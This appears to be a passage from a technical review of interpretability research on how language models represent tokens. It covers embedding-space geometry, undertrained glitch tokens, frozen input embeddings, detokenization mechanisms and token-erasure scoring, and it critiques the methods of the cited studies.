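A second test allows the dimension to differ between small and large scales. Up close, a long narrow strip of paper is two-dimensional. Once r exceeds the strip's width, only its length matters and the slope falls from 2 to 1. The strip is an example of a fiber bundle, a shape in which every point of a base (here the length) carries an identical copy of a second shape (the width). Robinson and colleagues prove that in a smooth fiber bundle the slope can fall as r grows but can't rise, so a significant rise rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis as well. They tested for a rise at smaller and at larger radii, with a significance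 threshold of 0.001.

They illustrate the procedure with three GPT-2 tokens. The line for "#" is straight, with a slope of about 53. The line for "¢" has a bend at a distance of about 3.9, and the line for "$" has two, at 3.8 and 4.0, the second of them upwards. (None of these bends reaches the threshold.) Across the full vocabularies, the counts were:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected, smaller radius | Fiber bundle rejected, larger radius |
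| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

These are only 0.10–0.14% of the tokens. If the threshold applied to each token separately, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections among 50,000 tokens and 32 among 32,000, which is close to the manifold counts. The published p-values account for multiple testing, but how far the full lists can be trusted depends on whether that correction covers all the tokens or only the several tests at each one. The smallest p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁹ for "clojure" in Llemma-7B, are too small to be due to chance under either correction. Some of the irregularities are therefore probably real, but the full lists deserve less confidence.

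Robinson and colleagues also argue from the estimated dimensions. A manifold should have a single dimension, but at smaller radii a quarter of GPT-2's tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more. This is a better argument, if the estimates are good. But for Llemma-7B the lower quartile, median and upper quartile are all exactly 4,096, the full width of the model, which looks more like an upper limit of the method than a measurement.

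Any such test can rule out only surfaces with limited curvature, because a finite set of points always fits on some smooth surface that bends sharply enough. The researchers chose the curvature limit by looking at the plots for a random sample of tokens.

They expect irregular tokens to matter for prompts. Of two prompts with the same meaning, the one that contains an irregular token should get less stable answers. In support they prove that for nearly all transformers, irregularities in the input carry through to the output if the output is long enough, specifically if

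m > 2wd / ℓ

where m is the number of output tokens (which must not exceed w), w is the length of the context, ℓ is the model's width, and d is the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all the tokens. For Mistral-7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and d is about 48, so 97 tokens of output are enough. For GPT-2 the same calculation requires 1,038 tokens, more than its context of 1,024, so the theorem applies only if the true dimension is lower than the small-radius estimate.

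However, they did not test any of this with actual prompts. A model's input also consists only of rows of E, never points between them, so roughness between rows matters mainly to researchers who move embeddings around, measure distances along a supposed surface, or estimate a single intrinsic dimension for all of E.

It is unclear how the irregularities relate to meaning. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some come from words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", or from fragments such as "aunder", which can become "launder". But most common English words have several meanings, and GPT-2's irregular tokens also include "Malaysian" and "Thankfully", which don't. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical token lists but quite different irregular tokens, so irregularity can't be a property of the word alone. The irregularities are also compatible with everything in the previous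 section, because "Nissan" can be next to "Mazda" whether or not the region around them is smooth.

### Points that match no token

The rows of E occupy a tiny part of the embedding space, and a researcher can feed a model a vector from anywhere else. In *Mapping the semantic void*, the blogger mwatkins (2023) did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and an embedding width of 4,096.

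Nearly all rows of the embedding matrix lie about 2 units from the origin and about 1 unit from the centroid (the average of all rows), which is 1.718 units from the origin. Nearly all tokens therefore lie in a ring-shaped zone where two thin spherical shells intersect, one centered on the origin and the other on the centroid.

In the comments, Dmitry Vaintrob replied that some of this follows from high-dimensional geometry and would appear even if the embeddings were random. The squared length of a random vector is a sum of thousands of independent terms, so it varies little between vectors. Another commenter, leogao, demonstrated this with 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, all drawn from one normal distribution centred away from the origin. Their distances from the origin cluster around 100 and their distances from their centroid around 32. Because the points would appear to form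 a shell around any reference point, this single cloud looks like two shells.

The figures for GPT-J closely fit a model in which each row is the centroid plus a random offset of length 1.003. Such an offset is almost at right angles to the centroid, so by Pythagoras' theorem each row should be √(1.718² + 1.003²) = 1.99 from the origin. Two such offsets are also almost at right angles to each other, so two rows should be √2 × 1.003 = 1.418 apart. The measured average was 1.419. The blogger conceded that training had nothing to do with the shells.

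Vaintrob pointed out that random vectors don't explain why the centroid is so far from the origin, and the discussion did not settle the cause. That distance implies an average cosine similarity of about 0.74 between rows, far above the 0.016–0.030 of recent models.

mwatkins picked 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.02 to 22,000. He inserted each point into a prompt as if it were a word and had GPT-J define it. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where the real tokens are, group membership was still the most common theme. Between about 2 and 200, many definitions described small, round or pointed objects, or holes. Beyond 500, definitions about groups became common again. The definitions varied most at distances of 5–10, where there are no tokens.

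These definitions may not show that concepts are arranged in layers around the centroid. GPT-J also gave "a person who is a member of a group" when the prompt contained an empty pair of quotation marks. That seems to be its default answer when it has nothing to define. If so, many of the definitions contain no information about the points they are supposed to define.

Joseph Miller also objected that the model rescales a vector to a standard length whenever a layer reads it. Much of what looks like a difference in distance is therefore a difference in direction. Seen from the origin, a point 1 unit from the centroid is typically about 30 degrees away from it, a point 10 units away is about 80 degrees, and a point 500 units away is almost exactly 90 degrees. Direction barely changes beyond 200 units, so it can't by itself explain why the answers still changed there. They may have changed because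 the unscaled vector stays in the residual stream, where a very long one outweighs what the layers add. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

Jan Kulveit guessed that distances of 5–10 are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander". If he is right, the varied definitions would show part of a richer dictionary. But the points being defined were random, not vectors that the model had computed for any phrase.

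### Rows that missed their training

The tokens closest to the centroid of GPT-J's embeddings include " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " RandomRedditorWithNo". Researchers call these glitch tokens, and early versions of ChatGPT failed to repeat such strings when users asked. Their positions in the embedding table reflect a lack of training, so being close to the centroid probably doesn't mean that a token is central to English.

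Undertrained tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer first, often from a different collection of text. A username that occurs thousands of times in the tokenizer's data gets its own token, but if the model's training data leaves out those pages, the token's row is barely trained. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out where such rows should end up. When the input and output tables are separate, a row of E whose token is missing from the training text changes only through weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each update. The row therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its starting value, which is usually small, so a short row suggests that its token is undertrained.

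In the output matrix U, by contrast, every vector affects the predictions at every step. Training therefore pushes the vectors of all tokens that are never the correct next token the same way, and they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and measure each token's cosine distance from that average. In tied models, which use one table for both input and output, they apply this measure to the shared table.

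In GPT-J, many of these rows are near the centroid rather than the origin. That would fit the same account if the large shared offset applies to every row, trained or not, but this is speculation.

Land and Bartolo checked their candidates with repetitive prompts that make each model repeat ordinary tokens, and counted a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. For OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, both measures correlated strongly with how often each token occurred, across ten orders of magnitude. They confirmed 175 undertrained tokens by testing the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and 191 by testing all 49,575 tokens.

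| Model | Confirmed / tested | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 10 / 993 | FFIRMED |
| Llama-2-7b | 20 / 639 | _Mediabestanden |
| GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 | InstoreAndOnline |
| GPT-J | 200 / 999 | _SolidGoldMagikarp |
| Llama-3-8b | 556 / 2,540 | _ForCanBeConverted |
| Gemma-2B | 3,161 / 5,117 | _AcceptedLoading |

Under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, has hardly any. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J share a tokenizer, but GPT-J has three times as many under-trained tokens, probably because its training data differed more from the text used to train the tokenizer.

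Grouping nearby rows of the embedding table doesn't always group tokens by meaning. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, so a username, a fragment of computer code and a piece of a foreign word can form a group only because all three were rare in training. These clusters don't contain every glitch token, however. GlitchHunter, a detector that searches for them, found 63% of the glitch tokens on average. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later methods that use information from outside the embedding table. GlitchProber detects unusual attention patterns and unusual activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens after which the model is most uncertain.

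Land and Bartolo's correlation also holds for tokens well above the undertrained range. Throughout the vocabulary, a row's length and its direction relative to the unused tokens carry information about the token's frequency. This fits with how equally common words drift towards each other during training.

### What one row per token cannot hold

Some limits would remain even with perfect training and the right null model. The word "bank" has one embedding row for both riverbanks and lenders. That row can mix both senses, and sparse coding has recovered separate senses from word vectors. But the lookup returns the same row in every context, so only a later layer can determine which sense applies in "she swam to the bank".

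The embedding table has no entry for anything that depends on the surrounding words, such as what a sentence denies, who did what to whom, or whether "it" refers to the dog or the ball.

A name made of several tokens has no row either. For "Neil Young", the model looks up the same "Neil" row it uses for "Neil Armstrong" and the same "Young" row it uses for "Young people". Adding the two rows doesn't solve this, because the sum is the same for "Young Neil", and there is no particular reason for either row to encode Canadian folk rock. Even if E were perfectly organised, it could still leave out most of the people, places and phrases that a model can discuss.

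### Models with frozen input embeddings

Kozlowski and colleagues showed that editing a row of E changes a model's answers. This is evidence that a trained model uses the contents of E, but it doesn't show that a model needs them. To test whether it does, you can train a model whose input rows contain no learned meaning and stay fixed during training.

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, used pictures of the tokens as input embeddings. He drew each token in a standard font, resized the image to 32 × 32 pixels, converted it to a vector of 1,024 numbers, and kept that vector fixed throughout training. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens. Their loss curves were nearly identical to those of baselines with the same architecture and data but ordinary trainable embeddings.

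The paper also claims that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, but the evidence is unconvincing. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, one frozen model scored 22.29% and its trainable counterpart scored 11.37%, while random guessing would score 25%. A score as far below chance as 11.37% probably reflects a problem with the answer format or the scoring, so the gap between the two models is not evidence about reasoning.

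Pictures of tokens carry some information about meaning, since words like "walk" and "walked" look alike and mean similar things. When Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white pixels, the model still learned, but 5–10 times more slowly. So the form of the fixed vectors matters, but it's hard to tell from this comparison whether spelling or some numerical property made the difference.

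Two later studies used no pictures. Sixteen binary digits are enough to give each of 65,536 tokens a unique code, and in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) used each token's number in binary as its embedding, repeated 64 times to fill the model's width of 1,024. He trained three models of each type, with different random starting points, on 16–17 billion tokens. Average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.44 with a learned table, 2.36 with binary codes, and 2.39 with a scrambled version of the codes. The scrambled version matters because tokenizers tend to number tokens in a systematic order, so the plain codes may contain information about the tokens. The differences are no larger than those between repeated runs, and Bochkov doesn't claim that the fixed codes are better than a learned table or equivalent to it. He also says that near-chance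 scores, such as those on MMLU, can't show that two models are equally capable.

With more training a gap appeared. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained five models of 1.7–1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One had a learned table, and four had fixed 16-digit codes: plain, scrambled, rescaled to the usual length of an embedding, and plain with an extra layer. Accuracy in per cent was:

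| Test | Guessing | Learned table | Four fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (choose the best continuation) | 25 | 57.8 | 51.4–53.3 |
| PIQA (choose the better way to do a practical task) | 50 | 72.7 | 70.5–71.5 |
| LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage) | near 0 | 47.7 | 42.3–44.5 |

The fixed-code models score far above chance, so they have learned much about language from arbitrary labels. They do worse than the learned-table model on most tests, and there is no sign that they were catching up. Between 48 and 100 billion tokens, the learned-table model's lead over the best fixed version grew from 1.5 to 3.2 points on LAMBADA and stayed at about 4.4 on HellaSwag. The extra layer restored about two-thirds of the removed parameters, but the model with that layer still scored only 52.9% on HellaSwag, so lost capacity does not fully explain the gap. Each version was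 trained only once, so small differences among the fixed versions may be noise.

Bochkov wrote all three studies, and there seems to be no independent replication. Bochkov cites earlier experiments with frozen embeddings, by Kocmi and Bojar and others, but none that used minimal binary codes in this way. The main result is still plausible, because a network with many layers has many places to store what a token means.

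The experiments in the 2025 paper show that a model can work without learned meaning in the embedding matrix E, but they don't show that ordinary models store no meaning there. The paper's conclusion that meaning is not a property of the matrix is therefore too strong. The learned table's better scores suggest that meaning in E is useful when training can put it there.

The experiments also don't prove that the meaning has moved to the layers in between. Both of the 2026 studies kept a trainable U with its own vector for every token, and in the larger models that table has about 100 million parameters. A model with fixed input codes could still store a lot about each word in U, where training has the most direct effect. To rule that out, an experiment would have to freeze U as well as the input codes.

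## How does a model turn several tokens into one word?

Neither E nor U has a vector for "northeastern", so a model that treats it as one word has to build the representation in the layers between them, a process called detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The earlier paper described neurons in a model's first layers that responded to "Libertarian", a word the tokenizer had split in two. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues found more of these "compound word neurons" by training classifiers on neuron activity. These individual cases didn't show how many words a model joins, or how.

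Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (also called the MLP), and either could combine a word's tokens. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. It has several heads that work in parallel, and each computes a weighted sum of information from those positions. The MLP then processes each position separately, so it could combine the tokens only after attention has brought their information to the same position.

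### Words and nonwords

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) experimented mostly on Llama2-7B. They began with 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens between words but kept each one in a position where it normally occurs, so "ing" stayed at the end. They then took the hidden state at the last token of each item and used its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples to classify the item as a word or nonword, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

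In the first layers the classifier did little better than that. Its accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. It misclassified some rare words, such as "Unitarianism", as nonwords and some plausible nonwords, such as "nonwith", as words.

The classifier might only be detecting tokens that often occur together. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with at least three tokens. At the "h" of un-h-appiness, for example, the model has processed two tokens that do occur together, but it hasn't reached the end of a word. Accuracy at these positions was only 61%. This makes co-occurrence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model has processed one more token at the last position, and "appiness" narrows down which tokens came before it much more than "h" does.

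### Reading a word from its last token

The classifier separates words from nonwords but doesn't identify which word it is. To identify the word, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words that have their own row in E, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model the 100 tokens that came before the word in a Wikipedia article, followed by the pieces, then compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of E. This is the logit lens with E in place of U, since the aim is to identify the current word rather than the next one. A split counted as a success if the original word's row ranked first among the 32,000.

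They also tried typos, which usually make the tokenizer split a word into several tokens. "Develpoment", for example, becomes de, vel, p and oment. For typos, the target was the row for the correctly spelled word.

Words that really do take several tokens have no row to compare with, so the researchers turned to Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a language model to put a hidden state into words. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at a word's last token and inserted it at the position marked X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". If the model then wrote out all the tokens of the original word, they counted the word as recovered. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

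| Input | Method | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at some layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-token words, split artificially | Logit lens with E | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typo | Logit lens with E | about 40% | 66% |
| Words that take several tokens | Patchscopes | 64% | 77.4% |

Success rates peaked at about layer 15 for split words and typos, and at layers 5 to 7 for multi-token words. They fell in later layers, probably because the hidden state increasingly represents the next token. Removing the 100 tokens of context lowered the rates only slightly, so the model wasn't simply predicting the word from the text before it. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar trends.

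### Gathering the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces of a word at its last token, and the feed-forward networks then add a vector for the whole word. To test the first stage, they measured how strongly the second token attended to the first in 5,571 two-token words, and compared this with how strongly single-token words attended to the token before them. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), the two-token words attended significantly more to the previous token than the single-token words did. From layer 3 to layer 17, they attended less.

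Kamoda and colleagues found part of the reason in the model's weights, without running the model on any text. They studied the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which adds a vector p for the position to each token's embedding e. Leaving out some scaling factors and a bias, the attention score from the token at position i to the one at position j is

score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ

where W is a matrix of learned weights that differs from head to head. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ, depends only on the two tokens, and another, p_i W p_jᵀ, depends only on the two positions. (The bias adds two more terms, which depend only on the earlier token and its position.)

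The token term can therefore be computed for every pair in the vocabulary. Of the 50,257 tokens, "sap" and "Al" score highest in head 7 when the current token is "iens", forming "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the top three are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so the head also links the parts of names. Kamoda and colleagues compared these scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in a large collection of web text. Head 7 averaged 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Head 1, which instead gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, averaged only 0.40.

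The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens, whatever they are. Together, the two effects direct attention to tokens that are close by and often form a pair with the current one, which is what joining a word requires. But "of" and "the" also often appear side by side, and they don't need joining. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that something must turn the mechanism off for words that are already complete, but they haven't found it. Their analysis also covers only one layer of one small model from 2019, and the position terms come from GPT-2's learned position vectors, which most newer models lack.

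A high attention weight shows where a head reads from, but not whether the rest of the model depends on what the head reads. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested for this dependence by moving attention outputs between runs of Llama2-7B. They split single-token words in two and measured success by the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the state that the unsplit word produces, both at layer 30 of 32. The similarity was 0.91 for po + or and "poor", but only 0.48 for err + or and "error". In the best fifth of splits by similarity, the model's top next-token prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the worst fifth.

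Because "poor" and "error" both end in the token "or", any difference at that token must come from the first token, through attention. Busigin and Pinter replaced the layer 1 attention output at the "or" of "error" with the output from the "poor" run, and the final state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between the unsuccessful run and the successful one, more than replacing any other single component. In ordinary phrases that share a last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", a similar replacement closed only 6%.

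Three of the 32 heads in that layer account for most of the effect, but their output barely resembles the whole word's row in E. The average cosine similarity between the two is 0.053, only about three times the typical similarity of two random vectors of that width.

### Building the word

In the second stage, according to Kaplan and colleagues, the feed-forward networks supply the word itself. They repeated the typo experiment but applied the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward network instead of the full hidden state. The correct word appeared in at least one of these outputs 70% of the time, and typically a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. (The paper's introduction gives 85%.)

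The researchers then split words with common suffixes, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the feed-forward outputs at the suffix that matched the whole word, and set them to zero. This affected about 5% of layers, or one or two per word. Recovery of the whole word with the logit lens fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of feed-forward outputs at random made almost no difference. This result is partly built into the method, because removing the vectors that look most like "eating" naturally makes the sum look less like "eating".

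A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama2-7B for capital cities, using countries whose names are single tokens:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
| --- | --- |
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country removed | 41% |

The random-removal control shows that 14 of the 47 points lost would probably have been lost whichever outputs were removed. The remaining 33 points are good evidence that the model uses the targeted outputs. But random removals fall on all layers equally, while the targeted ones may be concentrated in layers where any removal does more harm. Removing random outputs from the same layers as the targeted ones would be a fairer comparison.

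Busigin and Pinter also found that attention and the feed-forward layer do different jobs. They paired splits that share a first piece, such as fo + lder, which works, and fo + od, which doesn't. With these pairs, replacing the feed-forward output in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, while replacing the attention output in that layer closed 1%, since attention carried nearly the same information in both runs.

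Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about what the feed-forward networks do. On one view, which dates to 2021 work by Geva and colleagues, a feed-forward network works like a table that returns a stored value when it finds a matching key. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the feed-forward output in layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor rose to 1, then declined beyond that. They argue that a table lookup would have produced a sudden jump.

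Even if the network looked up a stored vector, adding half of that vector would still have roughly half the effect, so a proportional effect doesn't rule out a lookup. Scaling the output tests how later layers respond to it, not how the network produced it. A test for a jump would have to change the network's input gradually, for example by fading out the signal from attention. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because Kaplan and colleagues describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer.

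The two studies conflict more seriously over which layers matter. When Busigin and Pinter removed the feed-forward output of any one layer after layer 3, the similarity stayed above 0.93. Kaplan and colleagues think the feed-forward networks play their role from about layers 3 and 4 onwards, and they found large effects from removing only one or two outputs per word. Differences in method may explain part of this. Kaplan and colleagues chose the layers separately for each word, and their logit lens measures similarity to a row of E. A hidden state can lose that similarity and still keep the information that later layers need. That wouldn't explain the drop in correct capitals, though. Nobody seems to have applied both measures to the same words.

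### Longer words, newer models and other languages

The more tokens a word has, the further information from the first token must travel to reach the last. Busigin and Pinter split words into up to six tokens, such as ant + ic + ipa + tion, and paired words that differ only in the first token. They then copied the whole hidden state at the last token from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. The state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for two-token words, while six-token words required the state after layer 6. The middle tokens pass information along. Replacing the hidden states at all the middle positions with those from the unsuccessful run reduced similarity to the whole word by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words.

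Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers required depended on how a model represents position. Models that use rotary encoding, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within 1–5 layers. Models with a learned vector for each position, like GPT-2, needed 5–10. A plausible reason is that an attention head can easily find the previous token if it has direct access to distances, but they haven't tested this.

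Models that share these stages may still combine word pieces differently. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) compared combinations of word pieces with whole-word representations, layer by layer, in five model families. The families fell into three groups with different patterns.

Splitting a text into single letters is the most extreme test. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions in this form. They compared the hidden state at every letter with E and counted a token of the normal text as recovered if it was among the top five matches anywhere in the question. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were:

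| Model | Accuracy, normal text | Change with single letters | Tokens recovered at the best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma and Qwen lost little accuracy, although they were trained on normal tokens. Qwen lost the least despite having the lowest recovery rate, so either it can work without rebuilding many of the words or it represents them in a form that E doesn't reveal. Within each family, however, larger models recovered more tokens in early layers and lost less accuracy.

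To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's output vector from the hidden states at its letters, from a chosen layer to the last. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in an early layer but changed little when they started in a late one. They conclude that the words are a necessary step. However, starting earlier also changes more layers, and the main results don't compare this with subtracting random directions, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the words. Their evidence about attention is more direct. When they stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another in only the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models.

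Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. Kaplan and colleagues also applied Patchscopes to frequent Arabic words in Llama2-7B and recovered only 16% of them, compared with 73% of words from English Wikipedia. They suggest that the model hasn't stored many Arabic words. The model may also have trouble writing the words out, since Arabic words usually take more tokens and a word counts as recovered only if every token is right.

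### Is there a stored entry?

When Patchscopes recovers "unhappiness", the hidden state must contain enough information to identify the word, because nothing else in the prompt does. But this information could take more than one form. The model may have added a stored vector for the whole word. Or the state may only contain the pieces and their order, and the second run may do the joining. The second run passes the vector through all 32 layers, including the early layers that normally join words, so it could complete work that the first run had barely started. This might be why Patchscopes works best with vectors from layers 5–7, while the logit lens, which does no further processing, works best around layer 15. (The two tests used different words, so there may be other reasons.)

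Later research shows how much the second run can contribute. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies, then used Patchscopes to have a copy without that training answer questions about these people from the trained model's hidden states. When both the names and the facts were made up, the copy got none right. When they reversed the roles, so that a model trained on such biographies read hidden states from one that wasn't, 24–50% of the answers were correct, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most about ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets an attempt at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues used the same model for both runs, so we can't tell from a correct answer in their test which run put the word together.

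The reading model's biases can also hide information that the hidden state contains. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models phrases that described objects in unusual colours, such as purple broccoli. They inserted the hidden state for "broccoli" into a question asking whether X was green or purple, and the models often answered "green". Answers were 12–28% less faithful to the context, depending on the model, for objects with a strong default colour than for other objects. Subtracting the scores that the model gives to "green" and "purple" without any context made the answers more faithful, so the hidden state contained at least some of the missing information. The 23% of multi-token words that Patchscopes never recovered may therefore include some that Llama2-7B represents as units.

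Both of these studies tested for facts and attributes, but having the model repeat a word may be a more reliable test. The most useful check would be to run the same prompt on nonwords. If a model could repeat "nonwith" from the hidden state at its last token as easily as "unhappiness", repeating a word would not be evidence that the model had stored it. Kaplan and colleagues had suitable nonwords but used them only for the classifier.

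Some of their other results don't depend on a second run. With the logit lens, they recovered the correctly spelled word for about 40% of typos at the best layer, which a record of the pieces alone would not explain. The capital-city experiment shows that the model uses the feed-forward outputs that match the country. The difference between the last and second-to-last tokens also suggests that the model responds to a completed word. But a general ability to judge which pieces fit together could produce that difference without an entry for each word, and the classifier's mistake with "nonwith" is what you would expect from such an ability.

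The experiments that intervene on feed-forward outputs are also limited to words that have their own row in E, because researchers need that row, or the hidden state it produces, to recognise the whole word inside the model. The word "folder" appeared as a single token many times during training, so the model already has a representation for the pieces to match. It has no such representation for "Neil Young" or "northeastern". Busigin and Pinter leave open whether their mechanism applies to rare words, technical terms and names, which an inner lexicon would have to contain. Feucht and colleagues did study such words, using the way hidden states lose information about earlier tokens, but that evidence is correlational.

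## Can the words and names a model has stored be listed?

Llama-2-7b's hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" at first clearly encodes that the previous token was "Star", but by about layer 9 this information is much harder to recover. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They take it as a sign that the model has started to treat the tokens as a unit, and they use it to list such units.

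### Erasure at the end of a word

For every layer, the researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at one position to identify the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. They tested the probes on 5,063 factual statements that Llama-2-7b completes correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". At the last token of the subject, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. Accuracy fell much less at the subject's earlier tokens. When the subject was a single token, the token before it stayed recoverable almost 100% of the time, so the effect doesn't come from just reaching the end of a subject.

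Multi-token words and names in Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. The tested sequences were about as rare in the probes' training data as other sequences, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the pattern.

But "erasure" may be too strong a word. A failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier can't read the information. Patchscopes could recover most multi-token words from layers 5–7, so those layers still held the information needed to spell them. The hidden state may identify the word as a whole, and the model can then generate the tokens from that.

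### From a score to a list

To find sequences that show this pattern, Feucht and colleagues define an erasure score. Let δ(t, i) be the probability that a probe gives to the correct token i places from position t, measured at layer 1, minus the same probability at layer 9. A large positive value means that the information has faded. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, the score is

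ψ = (δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) δ(t, i)) / (2n + 1)

For each position t in the sequence, the sum covers the two tokens before t (i = −1 and −2). The sign s is +1 if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the start. The score goes up when tokens inside the sequence become hard to recover and down when tokens before it do. The term δ(q, 0) also raises the score when the last token itself becomes hard to recover.

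Take "go to Calgary", which Llama-2-7b splits into _go, _to, _Cal, g and ary. With invented values for the drops, the score for "Calgary" works out like this:

| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Drop in probability | Counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ary | ary | 0.8 | for |
| ary | g | 0.9 | for |
| ary | _Cal | 0.7 | for |
| g | _Cal | 0.3 | for |
| g | _to | 0.1 | against |
| _Cal | _to | 0.1 | against |
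| _Cal | _go | 0.0 | against |

The total is 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5, and dividing by 7 gives 0.36. The fragment "gary" scores only 0.12, because the two drops for _Cal now count against it.

An algorithm computes this score for every possible sequence in a document. It keeps the highest-scoring one, then the next highest that doesn't overlap with it, and continues until every token belongs to a segment. Many segments are single tokens. The final list contains the multi-token segments that occur more than once, ranked by their average score.

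The score measures more than erasure. Only two drops can raise the score of a two-token sequence, so complete erasure would give it 2/5, or 0.40. Yet "storm", which the paper lists as two tokens, scores 0.72. By the formula, the rest can only come from earlier tokens becoming easier to recover between layers 1 and 9. In a sample from the Pile, a large public text collection, nine of Llama-2-7b's top ten entries score higher than erasure alone would allow.

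Applied to the same 500 Wikipedia articles, the method gave very different lists for the two models:

| | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequences on the list | 1,808 | 892 |
| Multi-token words or named entities | 44.9% | 5% |
| Share of the articles' multi-token words found | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Plausible entries | North Dakota, Mediterranean | Royal Navy, gold medalists |
| Doubtful entries | enn State, 0 Women | age of the United Kingdom |

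The 44.9% appears to be the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for names. If so, entries that are both, such as "Kuwait", are counted twice, and the real share is lower. Feucht and colleagues attribute the low figure for Llama-3-8b to its larger vocabulary, which leaves mostly phrases and pieces of code to assemble.

That explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody has a true list of what the model stores. Llama-3-8b may treat "may refer to:" as a unit, since the phrase opens thousands of Wikipedia pages, or the method may be wrong. Comparing the results with a list of words and names can't settle this, because every other kind of phrase would count as an error.

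If the method misses a word, that is hardly evidence that the model hasn't stored it. In a passage about Thelonious Monk on Feucht and colleagues' project page, the method finds "dramatic" and "silences" but leaves "improvisations" and "hesitations" split into pieces, though Llama-2-7b surely handles those words too. Recall also depends on the choice of layer, falling from 1.6% to 0.2–0.3% when layer 1 is compared with layer 5 or 13 instead of layer 9.

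A null model that cuts the same articles into random segments of the same lengths would show how many words and names turn up by chance. The score could also be tested on made-up town names. If the last token of a made-up name shows as much erasure as that of a real one, the score detects anything that looks like a name, rather than names the model has stored.

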